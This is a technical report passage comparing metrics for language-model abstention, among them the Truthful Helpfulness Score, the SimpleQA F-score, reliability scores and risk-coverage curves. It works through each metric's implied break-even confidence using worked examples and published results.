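Yang and colleagues deliberately left learned answers out and rely on the separate accuracy figure to track them. This works for M3 and M4, which are equally honest by the paper's definition but have accuracies of 50% and 100%. It does not work for M1 and M2, which both have an accuracy of 30%. A reader who looked at honesty and accuracy together would still prefer M1, because only the number of wrong answers shows that M2 is better.

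Yang and colleagues also measure accuracy loosely. They count a reply as correct if it contains the right answer, even when it also contains a phrase such as "I'm not able to". The same reply can therefore count as an abstention in the honesty score and as correct in the accuracy score, which explains how the two figures for Multisample on PKQA could add up to more than 100%.

Zhu and colleagues claim that most rival measures make the same mistake about M1 and M2, but part of that claim does not hold up. Two of the rivals come from Feng, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Don't Hallucinate, Abstain*. Reliable accuracy is the share of answered questions that the model gets right, and effective reliability is the number of correct answers minus the number of wrong ones, divided by all questions. On the totals in the table, both put M2 first:

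| | M1, as printed | M2, as printed | M1, from the totals | M2, from the totals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable accuracy | 0.80 | 0.778 | 0.60 | 0.667 |
| Effective reliability | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.15 |

The printed figures come out only if each answer is graded by whether the base model got the question right, which counts the 10 known questions that M1 now gets wrong as correct. This would make little difference in most of Feng and colleagues' own methods, where the system keeps or withholds an answer the model has already given. It matters a great deal when training has changed the answers, the situation Zhu and colleagues set out to study. Their counterexample works against the honesty score, whose printed values follow from its formula, but it doesn't show that every earlier measure fails.

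### The Truthful Helpfulness Score

Zhu and colleagues proposed the Truthful Helpfulness Score (THS) to balance honesty and helpfulness in a single number, with no settings for a researcher to choose. They plot the base model and the new model as points on a graph, with the share of correct answers on the horizontal axis and the share of wrong answers on the vertical axis. They then draw a line from the origin, where a model abstains on everything, through the base model's point.

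If the base model abstained at random, it would lose correct and wrong answers in the same proportion and move along this line towards the origin. A new model below the line has cut its errors by more than random abstention would for the same loss of correct answers. THS is the area of the triangle formed by the origin and the two models, divided by the largest possible area, with a minus sign if the new model lies above the line.

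The geometry reduces to a short formula. If the base model answers every question and has accuracy *a*, and the new model answers a share *c* of questions correctly and a share *w* wrongly, then

THS = c − (a / (1 − a)) × w

This is the same error penalty as in the honesty score. If training does not change any answers, the honesty score (as a fraction of 1) equals ½ + THS/(2a). Model A has a THS of 17.5 and Model B has 30.0, and dividing each by 1.2 and adding 50 gives their honesty scores of 64.6 and 75.0. Under that condition, the two scores always rank models trained from the same base and tested on the same questions in the same order.

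THS and the honesty score can disagree when answers change, and here THS fixes a fault in the honesty score. It gives M1 a score of 10 and M2 a score of 15, and it separates M3 (50) from M4 (100). THS also reflects losses in accuracy that the honesty score misses. In Yang and colleagues' experiment, the model fine-tuned to answer everything kept an honesty score of 50 while its accuracy on TriviaQA fell by 2.2 points. Its THS would be about −8.5.

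THS also keeps the honesty score's best feature, which is that random abstention always scores zero. *GRAIT* (2025), a later paper on refusal training that uses THS as its main measure, reports an example. Training LLaMA3-8B with a method called R-Tuning reduced its wrong answers on TriviaQA from 33.2% of questions to 28.3%, but also reduced its correct answers from 66.8% to 56.6%. The model was right on about two thirds of the questions it answered, both before and after. Its THS after training was −0.5, close to the zero it would have scored by declining 15% of questions at random.

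Because THS counts changed answers, it doesn't measure abstention alone. *GRAIT* also tested a version of LLaMA3-8B that had ordinary training on MMLU questions, with no "I don't know" examples. This model answered every question, but its accuracy rose from 66.8% to 69.5%, which gave it a THS of 8.0. The original model scored 15.7 when it was told it could say "I don't know". A reader who saw only these two scores might think the trained model had learned about half as much caution as the prompted one, even though it had learned none.

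*GRAIT* argues for THS on the ground that a single measure removes the difficulty of balancing several. The balancing still happens, but the base model's accuracy does it. These are the penalties implied by the base models' results in Zhu and colleagues' experiments, where NQ (Natural Questions) is a set of real search queries and ARC-c is a set of multiple-choice science questions:

| Base model | Test | Correct | Wrong | Implied error penalty |
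|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | NQ | 29.3% | 70.7% | 0.4 |
| LLaMA3-8B | NQ | 40.3% | 59.7% | 0.7 |
| LLaMA2-7B | TriviaQA | 54.0% | 46.0% | 1.2 |
| LLaMA3-8B | TriviaQA | 66.8% | 33.2% | 2.0 |
| LLaMA3-8B | ARC-c | 80.6% | 19.5% | 4.1 |

The penalty for a wrong answer is ten times as high in the last row as in the first. The penalty differs even between two models on the same questions, so their scores are not directly comparable. A model that declined exactly the questions it would have got wrong would have a THS equal to its base accuracy, which is 29.3 in the first row and 80.6 in the last. *GRAIT* reports that its method beats earlier ones by an average of 3.66 points of THS, but that average mixes tests with different penalties and maximum scores.

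The choice of penalty changes some of the reported rankings. With LLaMA3-8B on NQ, the simple prompt that permits "I don't know" has a THS of 5.0 and CRaFT has 0.4. Per 100 questions, the prompted model gives 12.1 more correct answers than CRaFT and 11.1 more wrong ones. The prompt scores higher because the penalty on NQ is only 0.7. With the same base model's TriviaQA penalty of 2.0, CRaFT would score about 10 points higher than the prompt.

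The comparison between *GRAIT*'s method and CRaFT on MMLU is just as sensitive to the penalty for wrong answers. With LLaMA3-8B, *GRAIT*'s method gets 50.4% right and 6.9% wrong, while CRaFT gets 53.3% right and 9.6% wrong. The score again subtracts about 2.0 times as much for a wrong answer as it adds for a right one, so *GRAIT*'s method leads by 36.4 to 34.0. If the two amounts were equal, CRaFT would lead by 0.2 points.

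The formula can also use a fixed penalty. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) uses the THS formula but replaces the base model's accuracy with a confidence threshold set in advance. A threshold of 75% then gives an error penalty of 3 for every model on every set of questions.

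## How much is an "I don't know" worth in other single-number scores?

The honesty score and THS base their penalty for a wrong answer on the base model's accuracy. Most other single-number scores either fix the penalty in the formula or vary it with the model's own results. Papers often don't state the penalty, but a reader can work it out with a rule engineers developed for deciding when a machine should decline to classify an input.

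### Chow's rule

*On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) describes the best way for a pattern-recognition system to choose between classifying an input and rejecting it. The system should reject the input when the probability that its best guess is right falls below a threshold, which depends on how bad an error is compared with a rejection. Engineers call this Chow's rule, after the paper's author.

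For a model answering questions, suppose that a correct answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses *k* points and an abstention earns nothing. If the model's answer has a probability *p* of being right, giving it has an expected score of

p − k(1 − p)

This is better than the zero for abstaining exactly when

p > k / (1 + k)

The right-hand side is the break-even confidence. It is 50% when the error penalty *k* is 1, 75% when *k* is 3 and 90% when *k* is 9.

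If a wrong answer is worth 0 and a correct answer is worth 1, an "I don't know" is worth k/(1 + k), which is also the break-even confidence. With a break-even confidence of 75%, an abstention is therefore worth three quarters as much as a correct answer.

A model can follow the rule well only if it can accurately estimate its chance of being right. In *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, which introduced SimpleQA, Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) asked models to state their confidence as a percentage and found that they consistently overstated it. If such a model answered whenever it claimed to be at least 75% sure, it would answer many questions on which its real chance of being right was below 75%. The break-even confidence still shows which behaviour a score rewards, even when a model cannot match that behaviour exactly.

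### Scores that fix the value

Accuracy scores an abstention the same as a wrong answer, as *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out. The hallucination rate scores it the same as a correct answer. The break-even confidence is therefore 0% for accuracy, which always favours a guess, and 100% for the hallucination rate, which never does.

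A score that subtracts the share of wrong answers from the share of correct ones puts an abstention halfway between the two, so the break-even confidence is 50%. TruthRL, a training method that Zhang and colleagues tested, uses the same weighting. It gives a model a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for an error, so the weighting affects what the model learns to do as well as how researchers grade it.

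In *Reliable Visual Question Answering*, Whitehead, Petryk and colleagues (2022) let the user choose the penalty for a wrong answer. They studied systems that answer questions about images, which could help people with visual impairments, who often can't check the answers themselves. Their score, Effective Reliability, gives credit for correct answers, nothing for abstentions and a penalty for wrong answers that depends on how serious an error would be where the system will be used. They reported results for penalties of 1, 10 and 100, which correspond to break-even confidences of 50%, 91% and 99%.

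The percentages are exact only for answers that are entirely right or entirely wrong, because the benchmark compares each answer with those of ten people. An answer that matches only one to three of them earns partial credit, and the penalty applies only if it matches none.

Whitehead and colleagues considered an earlier proposal to penalize abstentions too. If each abstention lost *d* points, the break-even confidence would fall to (k − d)/(1 + k). They set the penalty to zero partly because this gives the score a clear upper limit. A model that abstains on exactly the questions it would get wrong scores its ordinary accuracy, which is the highest score it can get by choosing when to abstain.

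Feng and colleagues use the name "effective reliability" only for the version with a penalty of 1. They also report abstain accuracy, the share of questions on which the model either gave a correct answer or withheld a wrong one. If an answer has a probability *p* of being right, giving it scores *p* on average and withholding it scores 1 − *p*, so the break-even confidence is again 50%.

*Reading Between the Lines* (2025) applies this score to models that read text in images, where an answer can be partly right. A model gets 0.6 for giving an answer that is 60% correct and 0.4 for withholding it.

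If abstaining does not change the model's answers, abstain accuracy equals the correct-minus-wrong score plus the share of unknown questions. That share is the same for every abstention method applied to the same model, so the two scores rank the methods in the same order.

Abstain accuracy is harder to compare between models because it can depend on how many questions each model gets right. A model that never abstains, for example, has an abstain accuracy equal to its plain accuracy, though Feng and colleagues describe the measure as independent of how well a model performs on the questions. In their tests, the average over methods and datasets was 0.524 for Mistral-7B, 0.537 for LLaMA2-70B and 0.616 for ChatGPT. They suggested that better models may also be better at abstaining, but ChatGPT may have scored higher partly because it got more questions right.

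The truthful rate, which appeared earlier in work on questions about images, has the same form. Cheng, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Can AI Assistants Know What They Don't Know?*, used it to test models trained to decline questions whose answers they don't know. After this training, Llama-2-7b-chat had a truthful rate of up to 78.96%.

The break-even confidence here is 50% only if the label "unknown" comes from a single answer. By default, Cheng and colleagues sampled ten answers to each question and counted it as known only if all ten were right. If the samples are independent, a question that the model gets right 80% of the time has about an 11% chance of counting as known and an 89% chance of counting as unknown. Abstaining then earns 0.89 on average and answering earns 0.80. The two are equal at a confidence of about 84%, which corresponds to an error penalty of about 5, instead of 1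 with single-answer labels, even though the formula is the same.

### Accuracy on attempted questions

Other formulas have no fixed break-even confidence because the value of an abstention depends on how the model handled the other questions. The simplest is the share of attempted questions that the model gets right. Wei and colleagues call it "correct given attempted", and Feng and colleagues call it "reliable accuracy".

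If a model has been right on 80% of its attempts, another answer should raise that score only if it has a better than 80% chance of being right. The break-even confidence always equals the current score, so when the model drops its weakest answers, both rise, and dropping more answers can raise the score again. A model could get the best expected score by answering only the question it was surest of.

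In an invented example from Zhang and colleagues, one model answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of those right, while another answers 80% and gets 90% of those right. The first model's accuracy on attempted questions is nine points higher, but it gives only about 5 correct answers per 100 questions, compared with 72 for the second.

The same effect appears in Feng and colleagues' main results. Their COMPETE method prompts other models to argue for alternative answers and abstains if the original model usually changes its answer. With ChatGPT on MMLU, the test of academic subjects, COMPETE had the highest reliable accuracy of 13 methods, at 94.7%, but ranked eleventh by correct minus wrong.

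The published scores imply that, per 100 questions, COMPETE gave about 32.4 correct answers and 1.8 wrong ones. A much simpler method, which withholds answers the model gave a low probability, had a reliable accuracy of only 77.4% but gave about 59.5 correct answers and 17.4 wrong ones. COMPETE is the better choice if avoiding one error is worth more than about 1.7 correct answers. Feng and colleagues recommend it when reliability is paramount, which seems fair. But they base their headline claim, that their methods win in 9 of 12 settings, on reliable accuracy, which ignores the correct answers lost by abstaining.

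### SimpleQA's F-score

Wei and colleagues wanted a single number that would reflect both how many questions a model gets right and how reliable its attempts are. They took the harmonic mean of accuracy and accuracy on attempted questions. With *c* correct answers, *w* wrong answers and *n* abstentions, this simplifies to

F = 2c / (2c + 2w + n)

The denominator counts each answered question twice and each abstention once. Replacing an abstention with an answer therefore adds 1 to the denominator, whether the answer is right or wrong. It adds 2 to the numerator if the answer is right, or 2*p* on average. Writing *D* for the old denominator, the expected score rises when

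(2c + 2p) / (D + 1) > 2c / D

which simplifies to *p* > *c*/*D*. Since *F* is 2*c*/*D*, the break-even confidence is half the current F-score.

Wei and colleagues warn that the F-score rewards guessing whenever a model is more than 50% sure, a point they credit to Adam Kalai. This understates the problem, because 50% is the break-even confidence only for a model with a perfect score. GPT-4o had an F-score of 38.4%, so it would have gained from any guess with a better than 19% chance of being right. Claude 3 Haiku, which scored 8.2%, would have needed only a 4% chance. The implied error penalty can never exceed 1, however harmful errors might be in practice.

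An example that Wei and colleagues use to explain the F-score shows how lightly it penalizes errors. A model that answers every question and gets 30% right has an F-score of 30%. A model that is right on 80% of its attempts reaches about the same score by answering only 19% of all questions correctly. The second model gives 11 fewer correct answers per 100 questions, but also about 65 fewer wrong ones.

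Their results include a similar pair. GPT-4o answered 38.2% of questions correctly and 60.8% wrongly, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 28.9% correctly and 36.1% wrongly. GPT-4o's F-score was slightly higher, at 38.4% against 35.0%. But if a wrong answer does at least 0.4 times as much harm as a correct answer does good, Claude 3.5 Sonnet is the better choice on these figures.

Pan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?*, tested how the scores change when a model becomes more cautious. They used four different system prompts, the standing instructions that come before a user's question, to make models decline more or fewer SimpleQA questions. For all five models compared, the run with the most refusals had a lower F-score than the run with the fewest, but higher accuracy on attempted questions. One would expect this disagreement from the two scores' break-even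 confidences.

As an alternative to the F-score, Wei and colleagues suggest subtracting *p* points for each wrong answer, though they admit that the choice of *p* is somewhat arbitrary. With *p* = 9, a model scores above zero only if it gets more than 90% of its attempts right, and none of the models they tested came close. Pan and colleagues subtract *p* for every attempt, right or wrong, so *p* is itself the break-even confidence, above which answering is expected to score better than saying "I don't know". With *p* = 0.2, the break-even confidence is 20% in Pan and colleagues' formula and 17% in Wei and colleagues' formula.

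### The reliability score

Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Rejection Improves Reliability*, start from the same order of preference as OpenAI's guidance, with a correct answer above a refusal and a refusal above a wrong answer. They define truthfulness as the share of questions that a model does not answer wrongly, and then take a weighted average:

reliability = α × truthfulness + (1 − α) × accuracy

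With a fixed α, this is a clear way to state a preference. A correct answer counts in both terms, an abstention only in truthfulness, and a wrong answer in neither. An abstention is therefore worth α, and the break-even confidence is also α.

For their overall score, however, Xu and colleagues set α to the answer rate, the share of questions that the model answers. They reason that a model that rarely answers should get more encouragement to help, and one that nearly always answers should get more encouragement to be careful. If *s* is the answer rate, the formula reduces to

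reliability = accuracy + s(1 − s)

The second term is largest when the model answers exactly half of the questions, whether or not the answers are right. On a large test, one more answer changes the score in proportion to *p* + 1 − 2*s*, so the break-even confidence is 2*s* − 1. At an answer rate of 80%, that is 60%.

Below an answer rate of 50%, it is negative, so even an answer certain to be wrong raises the score. A model that answers half of the questions and gets them all wrong scores 25%, while a model that always abstains scores 0%. This contradicts the order of preference the score was supposed to express.

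Xu and colleagues' best model on an arithmetic test was in this range. They had trained it with RLKF, a form of reinforcement learning that rewards the model for refusing questions outside its knowledge. It answered 31.9% of questions correctly and 11.9% wrongly, for a reliability of 56.5%. If it had answered another 6.2% of the questions and got them all wrong, its reliability would have risen to 56.9%.

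The main result on that test holds despite the flaw. The untrained model with no system prompt answered 36.1% of questions correctly and 59.4% wrongly, so RLKF removed 47.5 wrong answers and 4.2 correct ones per 100 questions. That is a large improvement under almost any reasonable score.

### The same two models on every score

The table applies these scores to Models A and B from the running example. Model A gives 55 correct answers, 25 wrong answers and 20 abstentions, and Model B gives 42, 8 and 50. In the formulas, *c*, *w* and *n* are shares of all questions. Scores that can be negative are in points per 100 questions, and the rest are in percent.

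| Score | Formula | Break-even confidence | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | c | 0% | **55** | 42 |
| SimpleQA F-score | 2c / (2c + 2w + n) | half the score | **61.1** | 56.0 |
| Reliability | c + (c + w)n | 2(c + w) − 1 | **71** | 67 |
| Correct minus wrong | c − w | 50% | 30 | **34** |
| Abstain accuracy, truthful rate | c + abstentions on unknown questions | 50% | 70 | **74** |
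| Accuracy on attempted questions | c / (c + w) | the score itself | 68.8 | **84.0** |
| Effective Reliability, penalty 10 | c − 10w | 91% | −195 | **−38** |
| Hallucination rate (lower is better) | w | 100% | 25 | **8** |

Model A answers 30 more questions than Model B and gets 13 of them right, or 43%. Model A is the better choice for a user who prefers an answer with a 43% chance of being right to an "I don't know". Otherwise, Model B is better. The two models tie when the error penalty is 13/17, or about 0.76, which also puts the break-even confidence at 43%.

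This explains why some scores favour Model A and others favour Model B. Accuracy and the F-score both have a break-even confidence below 43% and favour Model A. The F-score's is 31% at Model A's results and 28% at Model B's. Reliability's break-even confidence rises from 0% at Model B's answer rate to 60% at Model A's, averaging 30% over that range. The scores that favour Model B all have a break-even confidence of 50% or more.

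With a penalty of 10, a program that always abstains scores 0, which beats both models. That ranking is reasonable if errors really are that harmful, since neither model is reliable enough for such a use.

### What does "abstention-aware accuracy" mean?

Terms like "abstention-aware accuracy" have no agreed formula. Researchers give similar names to different measures, and sometimes give the same name to measures that reward different behaviour.

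Wen and colleagues' survey defines abstention accuracy as correct answers plus justified abstentions, divided by all questions. The formula looks identical to Feng and colleagues' score, but which abstentions count as justified depends on whether the label describes the model's knowledge or the question.

Wilcox and colleagues use the survey's definition of abstention accuracy for their Arctic benchmark, where an abstention is right only if the correct option is missing. The break-even confidence is then the probability that the correct option is missing. If a model is certain that one of the options is correct but has no idea which, it should guess, because abstaining earns nothing. In Feng and colleagues' version, abstaining would usually earn the same model a point, and it should abstain unless its best guess has a better than 50% chance of being right.

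*Do LLMs Know When to NOT Answer?* (2024) keeps two accuracies separate, one for picking the correct option on answerable questions and one for abstaining on unanswerable ones. *Dr. No* (2026), which tests models on questions about images, combines the same two rates into a harmonic mean. Like the MB-Score, this gives no credit for always answering or always abstaining, but the weight on each rate depends on how unbalanced the two are. If a model gets 80% of the answerable questions right and abstains on 40% of the unanswerable ones, a small improvement in the abstention rate adds four times as much to the score as an equal improvement in accuracy on answerable questions.

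The main score for MM-UPD, another benchmark in *Dr. No*, is stricter. Each question has an answerable and an unanswerable version, and the model gets credit only if it handles both correctly.

*MKA* (2025), which decides when to abstain by comparing a model's answers across languages, starts with a composite accuracy that covers both answers and abstentions, then multiplies it by the share of questions answered to get "effective accuracy". The paper acknowledges that this measure is biased towards answering and suggests an exponential weight to reduce the bias. "Effective reliability", despite the similar name, has no such multiplier.

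The most confusing case may be *Chinese SafetyQA* (2024), a benchmark of short factual questions about safety topics. It reports a SimpleQA-style F-score but calls it "accuracy" in most of the paper. Accuracy and F-score can differ by several points for a model that often abstains. On SimpleQA, for instance, Claude 3 Opus had an accuracy of 23.5% and an F-score of 29.3%.

### Abstaining at random on a hard benchmark

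Random abstention leaves the honesty score at 50, but it changes most of the scores above. Zhang and colleagues note that withholding answers at random lowers the hallucination rate without improving any decision. Random abstention also lowers accuracy and the F-score, but accuracy on attempted questions stays the same on average.

When the score is correct answers minus wrong answers, declining a question raises it if the answer would have been wrong and lowers it by the same amount if the answer would have been right. Abstention therefore raises the score whenever more than half of the withheld answers would have been wrong. If the questions are hard enough that a model gets less than half of its attempts right, abstaining at random will usually raise the score.

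SimpleQA was a hard benchmark in this sense for the models of 2024, and Wei and colleagues had designed it to be. The people writing the questions could keep one only if at least one of four answers from OpenAI models was wrong. All eight models in the paper got fewer than half of their attempts right, so all eight have a negative score. Here are four of them:

| Model | Correct | Wrong | F-score | Correct minus wrong |
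|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o1-preview | 42.7 | 48.1 | 44.8 | −5.4 |
| GPT-4o | 38.2 | 60.8 | 38.4 | −22.6 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 5.1 | 19.6 | 8.2 | −14.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 8.6 | 90.5 | 8.6 | −81.9 |

A program that always abstains would score 0 on correct minus wrong and come first. Claude 3 Haiku scores higher than GPT-4o on this measure, although GPT-4o gave more than seven times as many correct answers and was right on a larger share of its attempts. If GPT-4o had declined half of its questions at random, its score would have risen to about −11.3, and it would have overtaken Claude 3 Haiku without getting any better at distinguishing questions it could answer correctly from those it couldn't.

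The ranking is defensible if an error does as much harm as a correct answer does good, because a user is then better off with no answer than with one that is wrong more often than right. But when a model is wrong that often, a rise in its score after training is little evidence of better judgement, because declining more questions of any kind would also have raised it. Random abstention would lower the score of a stronger model such as Gemini 3 Pro, which got 71% of SimpleQA questions right when it had to answer. To raise that score, a method has to find questions on which the model is unusually weak.

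Abstain accuracy behaves the same way. One of Feng and colleagues' tests asked models to identify propaganda techniques in news articles. With LLaMA2-70B, a method that abstains when repeated answers disagree had an abstain accuracy of 76.0% and a correct-minus-wrong score of −3.0 points. These two scores imply that the model would have got about 79% of the questions wrong if it had answered them all, so always abstaining would have had an abstain accuracy of about 79%.

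The reliability score is even easier to raise by refusing at random, because it gives a bonus for answering about half of the questions. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Xu and colleagues' untrained model answered almost everything, was right a quarter of the time and had a reliability of 26.2%. Withholding answers at random so that it answered only 62.5% of the questions would have raised that to about 39.1%. RLKF reached 41.5%, and the best of the other methods reached 36.4%. RLKF also raised accuracy on attempted questions from 25.0% to 29.6%, which random refusal would not be expected to do, but random refusal alone could have produced most of RLKF's 15-point gain in reliability.

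## What do risk-coverage curves show that a single number hides?

Every score in the previous section measures a model at one level of caution. A developer can often make the same model more or less cautious, and a score at one setting doesn't show how the model would perform at another. Researchers who study classifiers, programs that sort inputs such as images into categories, deal with this by plotting risk, the error rate on the inputs the classifier answers, against coverage, the share of inputs it answers.

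Coverage is the share of all questions that the model answers. Risk is the share of those answers that are wrong, so it equals 100% minus accuracy on attempted questions. In the running example, Model A has 80% coverage and 31.3% risk (25 wrong out of 80), and Model B has 50% coverage and 16% risk (8 wrong out of 50).

El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, described a trade-off between risk and coverage and set out to find its limits. At one end, the system accepts every input and makes its usual number of errors. At the other end, it makes no errors, which any system can achieve by rejecting every input. El-Yaniv and Wiener proved that for some kinds of classifier, there are data on which rejecting everything is the only way to guarantee zero errors.

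### A curve from ten answers

To draw a risk-coverage curve, a developer needs a confidence estimator, which scores how likely each answer is to be right. The system gives every answer whose score reaches a threshold and withholds the rest. Only the order of the scores affects the curve, so they don't have to be accurate probabilities. In *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017) got good results on images with a simple estimator, the highest value in the network's final layer.

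Suppose a model answers ten questions and gets seven right. The table starts with a confidence threshold so high that the model gives only its most confident answer. Each later row lowers the threshold just enough for the model to give one more answer.

| Threshold | Newly accepted answer | Coverage | Wrong answers so far | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | right | 10% | 0 | 0% |
| 95% | right | 20% | 0 | 0% |
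| 91% | right | 30% | 0 | 0% |
| 88% | right | 40% | 0 | 0% |
| 82% | wrong | 50% | 1 | 20.0% |
| 75% | right | 60% | 1 | 16.7% |
| 67% | wrong | 70% | 2 | 28.6% |
| 58% | wrong | 80% | 3 | 37.5% |
| 44% | right | 90% | 3 | 33.3% |
| 31% | right | 100% | 3 | 30.0% |

As coverage increases, risk peaks at 37.5% and then falls to 30%, the model's ordinary error rate, because the two least confident answers happen to be right.

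*Bias-Reduced Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Neural Classifiers* (Geifman, Uziel and El-Yaniv, 2018) summarises such a curve by the area under it, calculated as the average of the risks in the last column. Here the ten risks add up to 166%, so the area is 16.6%. A lower area is better. If the confidence numbers were random, the expected risk at every coverage would be 30%, and so would the expected area.

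Another summary is the largest coverage that keeps risk at or below a given limit. For a limit of 10%, that coverage is 40% here. With only ten answers, a single error puts the risk above 10% at any coverage below 100%, but a test with thousands of questions can include some errors and stay within the limit.

### Choosing a point on the curve

*Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024) describes two ways to choose where on the curve a system should operate. A developer can set a maximum risk and maximize coverage, or set a minimum coverage and minimize risk.

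Geifman and El-Yaniv fix the level of risk instead of stating an error penalty, which they think people often can't do meaningfully. Their example is an autopilot that hands control back to the driver when it is unsure, where it is hard to say how bad a needless handover is compared with a driving error.

Their method uses labelled examples to find a threshold that keeps the true risk below the developer's limit with 99.9% probability. They tested it on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, with a classifier that was right about 93.5% of the time. With a risk limit of 1%, the system still classified 78.6% of the test images.

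A limit on risk still implies an error penalty, though. The limit applies to the average of all accepted answers, while Chow's rule applies to the answer at the threshold, which is usually much less reliable than the average. Geifman and El-Yaniv's figures show how far apart the two can be:

| Change in the risk limit | Change in coverage | Newly accepted answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| From 1% to 2% | 78.6% to 84.7% | about 9% |
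| From 5% to 6% | 96.0% to 97.8% | about 50% |

A developer who moves the limit from 5% to 6% accepts one new error for each new correct answer. The change is worthwhile only if the error penalty is about 1 or less, even though a 6% limit sounds strict.

### What the area hides

A second confidence estimator (Estimator 2) could rank the same ten answers as the one in the table above (Estimator 1), but put the three wrong ones in first, ninth and tenth place. Pairing each of the seven right answers with each of the three wrong ones gives 21 pairs, and both estimators rank the right answer higher in 14 of them. By that count, they are equally good at ranking.

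| | Estimator 1 | Estimator 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Area under the curve | 16.6% | 32.4% |
| Risk at 40% coverage | 0% | 25% |
| Risk at 80% coverage | 37.5% | 12.5% |
| Coverage at 10% risk | 40% | none |
| Coverage at 15% risk | 40% | 80% |

By area under the curve, Estimator 1 is almost twice as good, and Estimator 2 looks slightly worse than random. But a developer who wants a chatbot to answer 80% of questions should choose Estimator 2, because it would let through one error instead of three.

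The area penalizes Estimator 2 heavily because the most confident answer counts toward the risk in all ten rows. At 10% coverage it is the only answer, so if it is wrong the risk is 100%. An error in first place adds 29.3 points to the area, compared with 1 point for an error in last place. Almost two thirds of Estimator 2's area comes from coverages of 40% or less.

Many developers would never use such a low coverage. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) interprets the area as the expected risk if someone picks the target coverage uniformly at random. This is a reasonable summary for someone who has no idea what coverage they will need, but developers usually have some idea.

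The whole curve also lets readers choose their own error penalty. Suppose each user of our two estimators sets the threshold that gives the best score for their own penalty. With a penalty of 3, Estimator 1 does best by giving four answers and Estimator 2 by giving eight, and both score 4 points. Estimator 2 is better for any penalty between 0 and 3, and Estimator 1 is better for any penalty above 3, so a ranking based on a single number will be wrong for one of these groups of users.

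The area also mixes how well the model answers with how well the estimator ranks the answers. A model that is right 95% of the time and has random confidence scores has an expected area of 5%. On a long test, a model that is right only 70% of the time also has an area of about 5% if its estimator ranks every right answer above every wrong one.

### An example with scientific claims

*Knowing When Not to Answer* (Abdaljalil, Serpedin and Kurban, 2026) used risk-coverage curves to compare six language models on two scientific benchmarks. SciFact tests whether evidence supports or refutes a claim, and PubMedQA contains biomedical questions answered yes, no or maybe. Each language model broke the claims and questions into simpler conditions. A separate model, the same in every run, then checked those conditions against the evidence and produced the confidence scores.

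The paper's summary figures don't support its conclusion that the curves reveal differences in reliability among the six models that accuracy does little to separate. On SciFact, accuracy ranged from 39.5% to 40.5% and the area under the curve from 0.221 to 0.228, so neither separated the models. On PubMedQA, accuracy ranged from 35% to 56%, while the area ranged more narrowly, from 0.389 to 0.464. The similar curves aren't surprising, since the same checking model produced all the confidence numbers.

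Single points on the curves are more informative than the areas. On SciFact, withholding the least confident 20% of answers lowered the risk from about 60% to about 50% for every model. On PubMedQA it raised the risk for all six models, though the paper says that abstaining reduced errors on both benchmarks. For Flan-T5, the most accurate model on that benchmark, the risk rose from 44.0% to 46.3%. This implies that only about 35% of the withheld answers were wrong, so they were more accurate on average than the answers the system gave. A developer planning to answer 80% of questions would need to know this and couldn't learn it from the area.

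The areas also seem to depend on the risk assumed at very low coverage. In one control experiment, the system got every SciFact claim wrong, so the risk was 100% at every coverage and the area should have been 1. Abdaljalil and colleagues instead report 0.843 and 0.833 for the two models they tried. Starting the curve at zero risk and zero coverage, with a straight line to the first measured point, would produce such figures.

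### Repairs to the area

Geifman and colleagues proposed a correction in the same paper that introduced the area. They wanted to measure the confidence estimator alone, so they subtract the area that a perfect estimator would achieve with the same answers. For a model with error rate *r*, the perfect estimator's area is approximately

r + (1 − r) ln(1 − r)

In one example, an image classifier had an error rate of 29% at full coverage and about 6% at half coverage. A perfect confidence estimator would have had zero risk up to 71% coverage and an area under the risk-coverage curve of 0.048. The excess area is the difference between the classifier's actual area and this minimum.

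Excess area still depends partly on accuracy. A random estimator's expected area equals the error rate *r*, so its excess area is −(1 − r) ln(1 − r). This is 25 points for a model with 70% accuracy and 5 points for one with 95%, although the confidence scores are equally useless in both cases. Excess area also gives errors among the most confident answers the same large weight as before, because subtracting a constant doesn't change how errors are weighted.

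Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, change the quantity on the vertical axis instead. Their generalised risk divides the wrong answers by all questions, including those the system declined, so it equals the hallucination rate in this report. When two systems have the same coverage, generalised risk ranks them in the same order as ordinary risk.

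The difference appears after averaging over coverages. In the ten-answer example, an error in first place adds 10 points to the generalised-risk area, one in second place adds 9, and so on down to 1 point for last place. Moving an error from second to first place adds 10 points to the ordinary-risk area but only 1 to the generalised-risk area. Both estimators have a generalised-risk area of 13%, which is consistent with their ranking the same number of pairs correctly.

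For a smooth curve, the new area follows from two numbers. If *a* is the model's accuracy and *q* is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, then

area = (1 − q) × a × (1 − a) + ½(1 − a)²

This is half the probability that, of two answers drawn at random, either both are wrong or only the more confident one is. For the ten answers, the formula gives 11.5% because it treats the curve as continuous. Improving either *a* or *q* while the other stays fixed always improves the area. That isn't true of the ordinary area, which differs between Estimators 1 and 2 even though *a* and *q* are the same for both.

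Traub and colleagues compared the old and new measures on 13 confidence estimators and six image datasets. On five of the six datasets, the three best estimators differed between the two measures. On CIFAR-10, one method had higher accuracy and better ranking than another but a worse area under the ordinary risk-coverage curve, because it made a few of its 446 errors with very high confidence. The images behind those few errors were ambiguous or mislabeled, so the ordinary area may also give too much weight to a benchmark's labeling mistakes.

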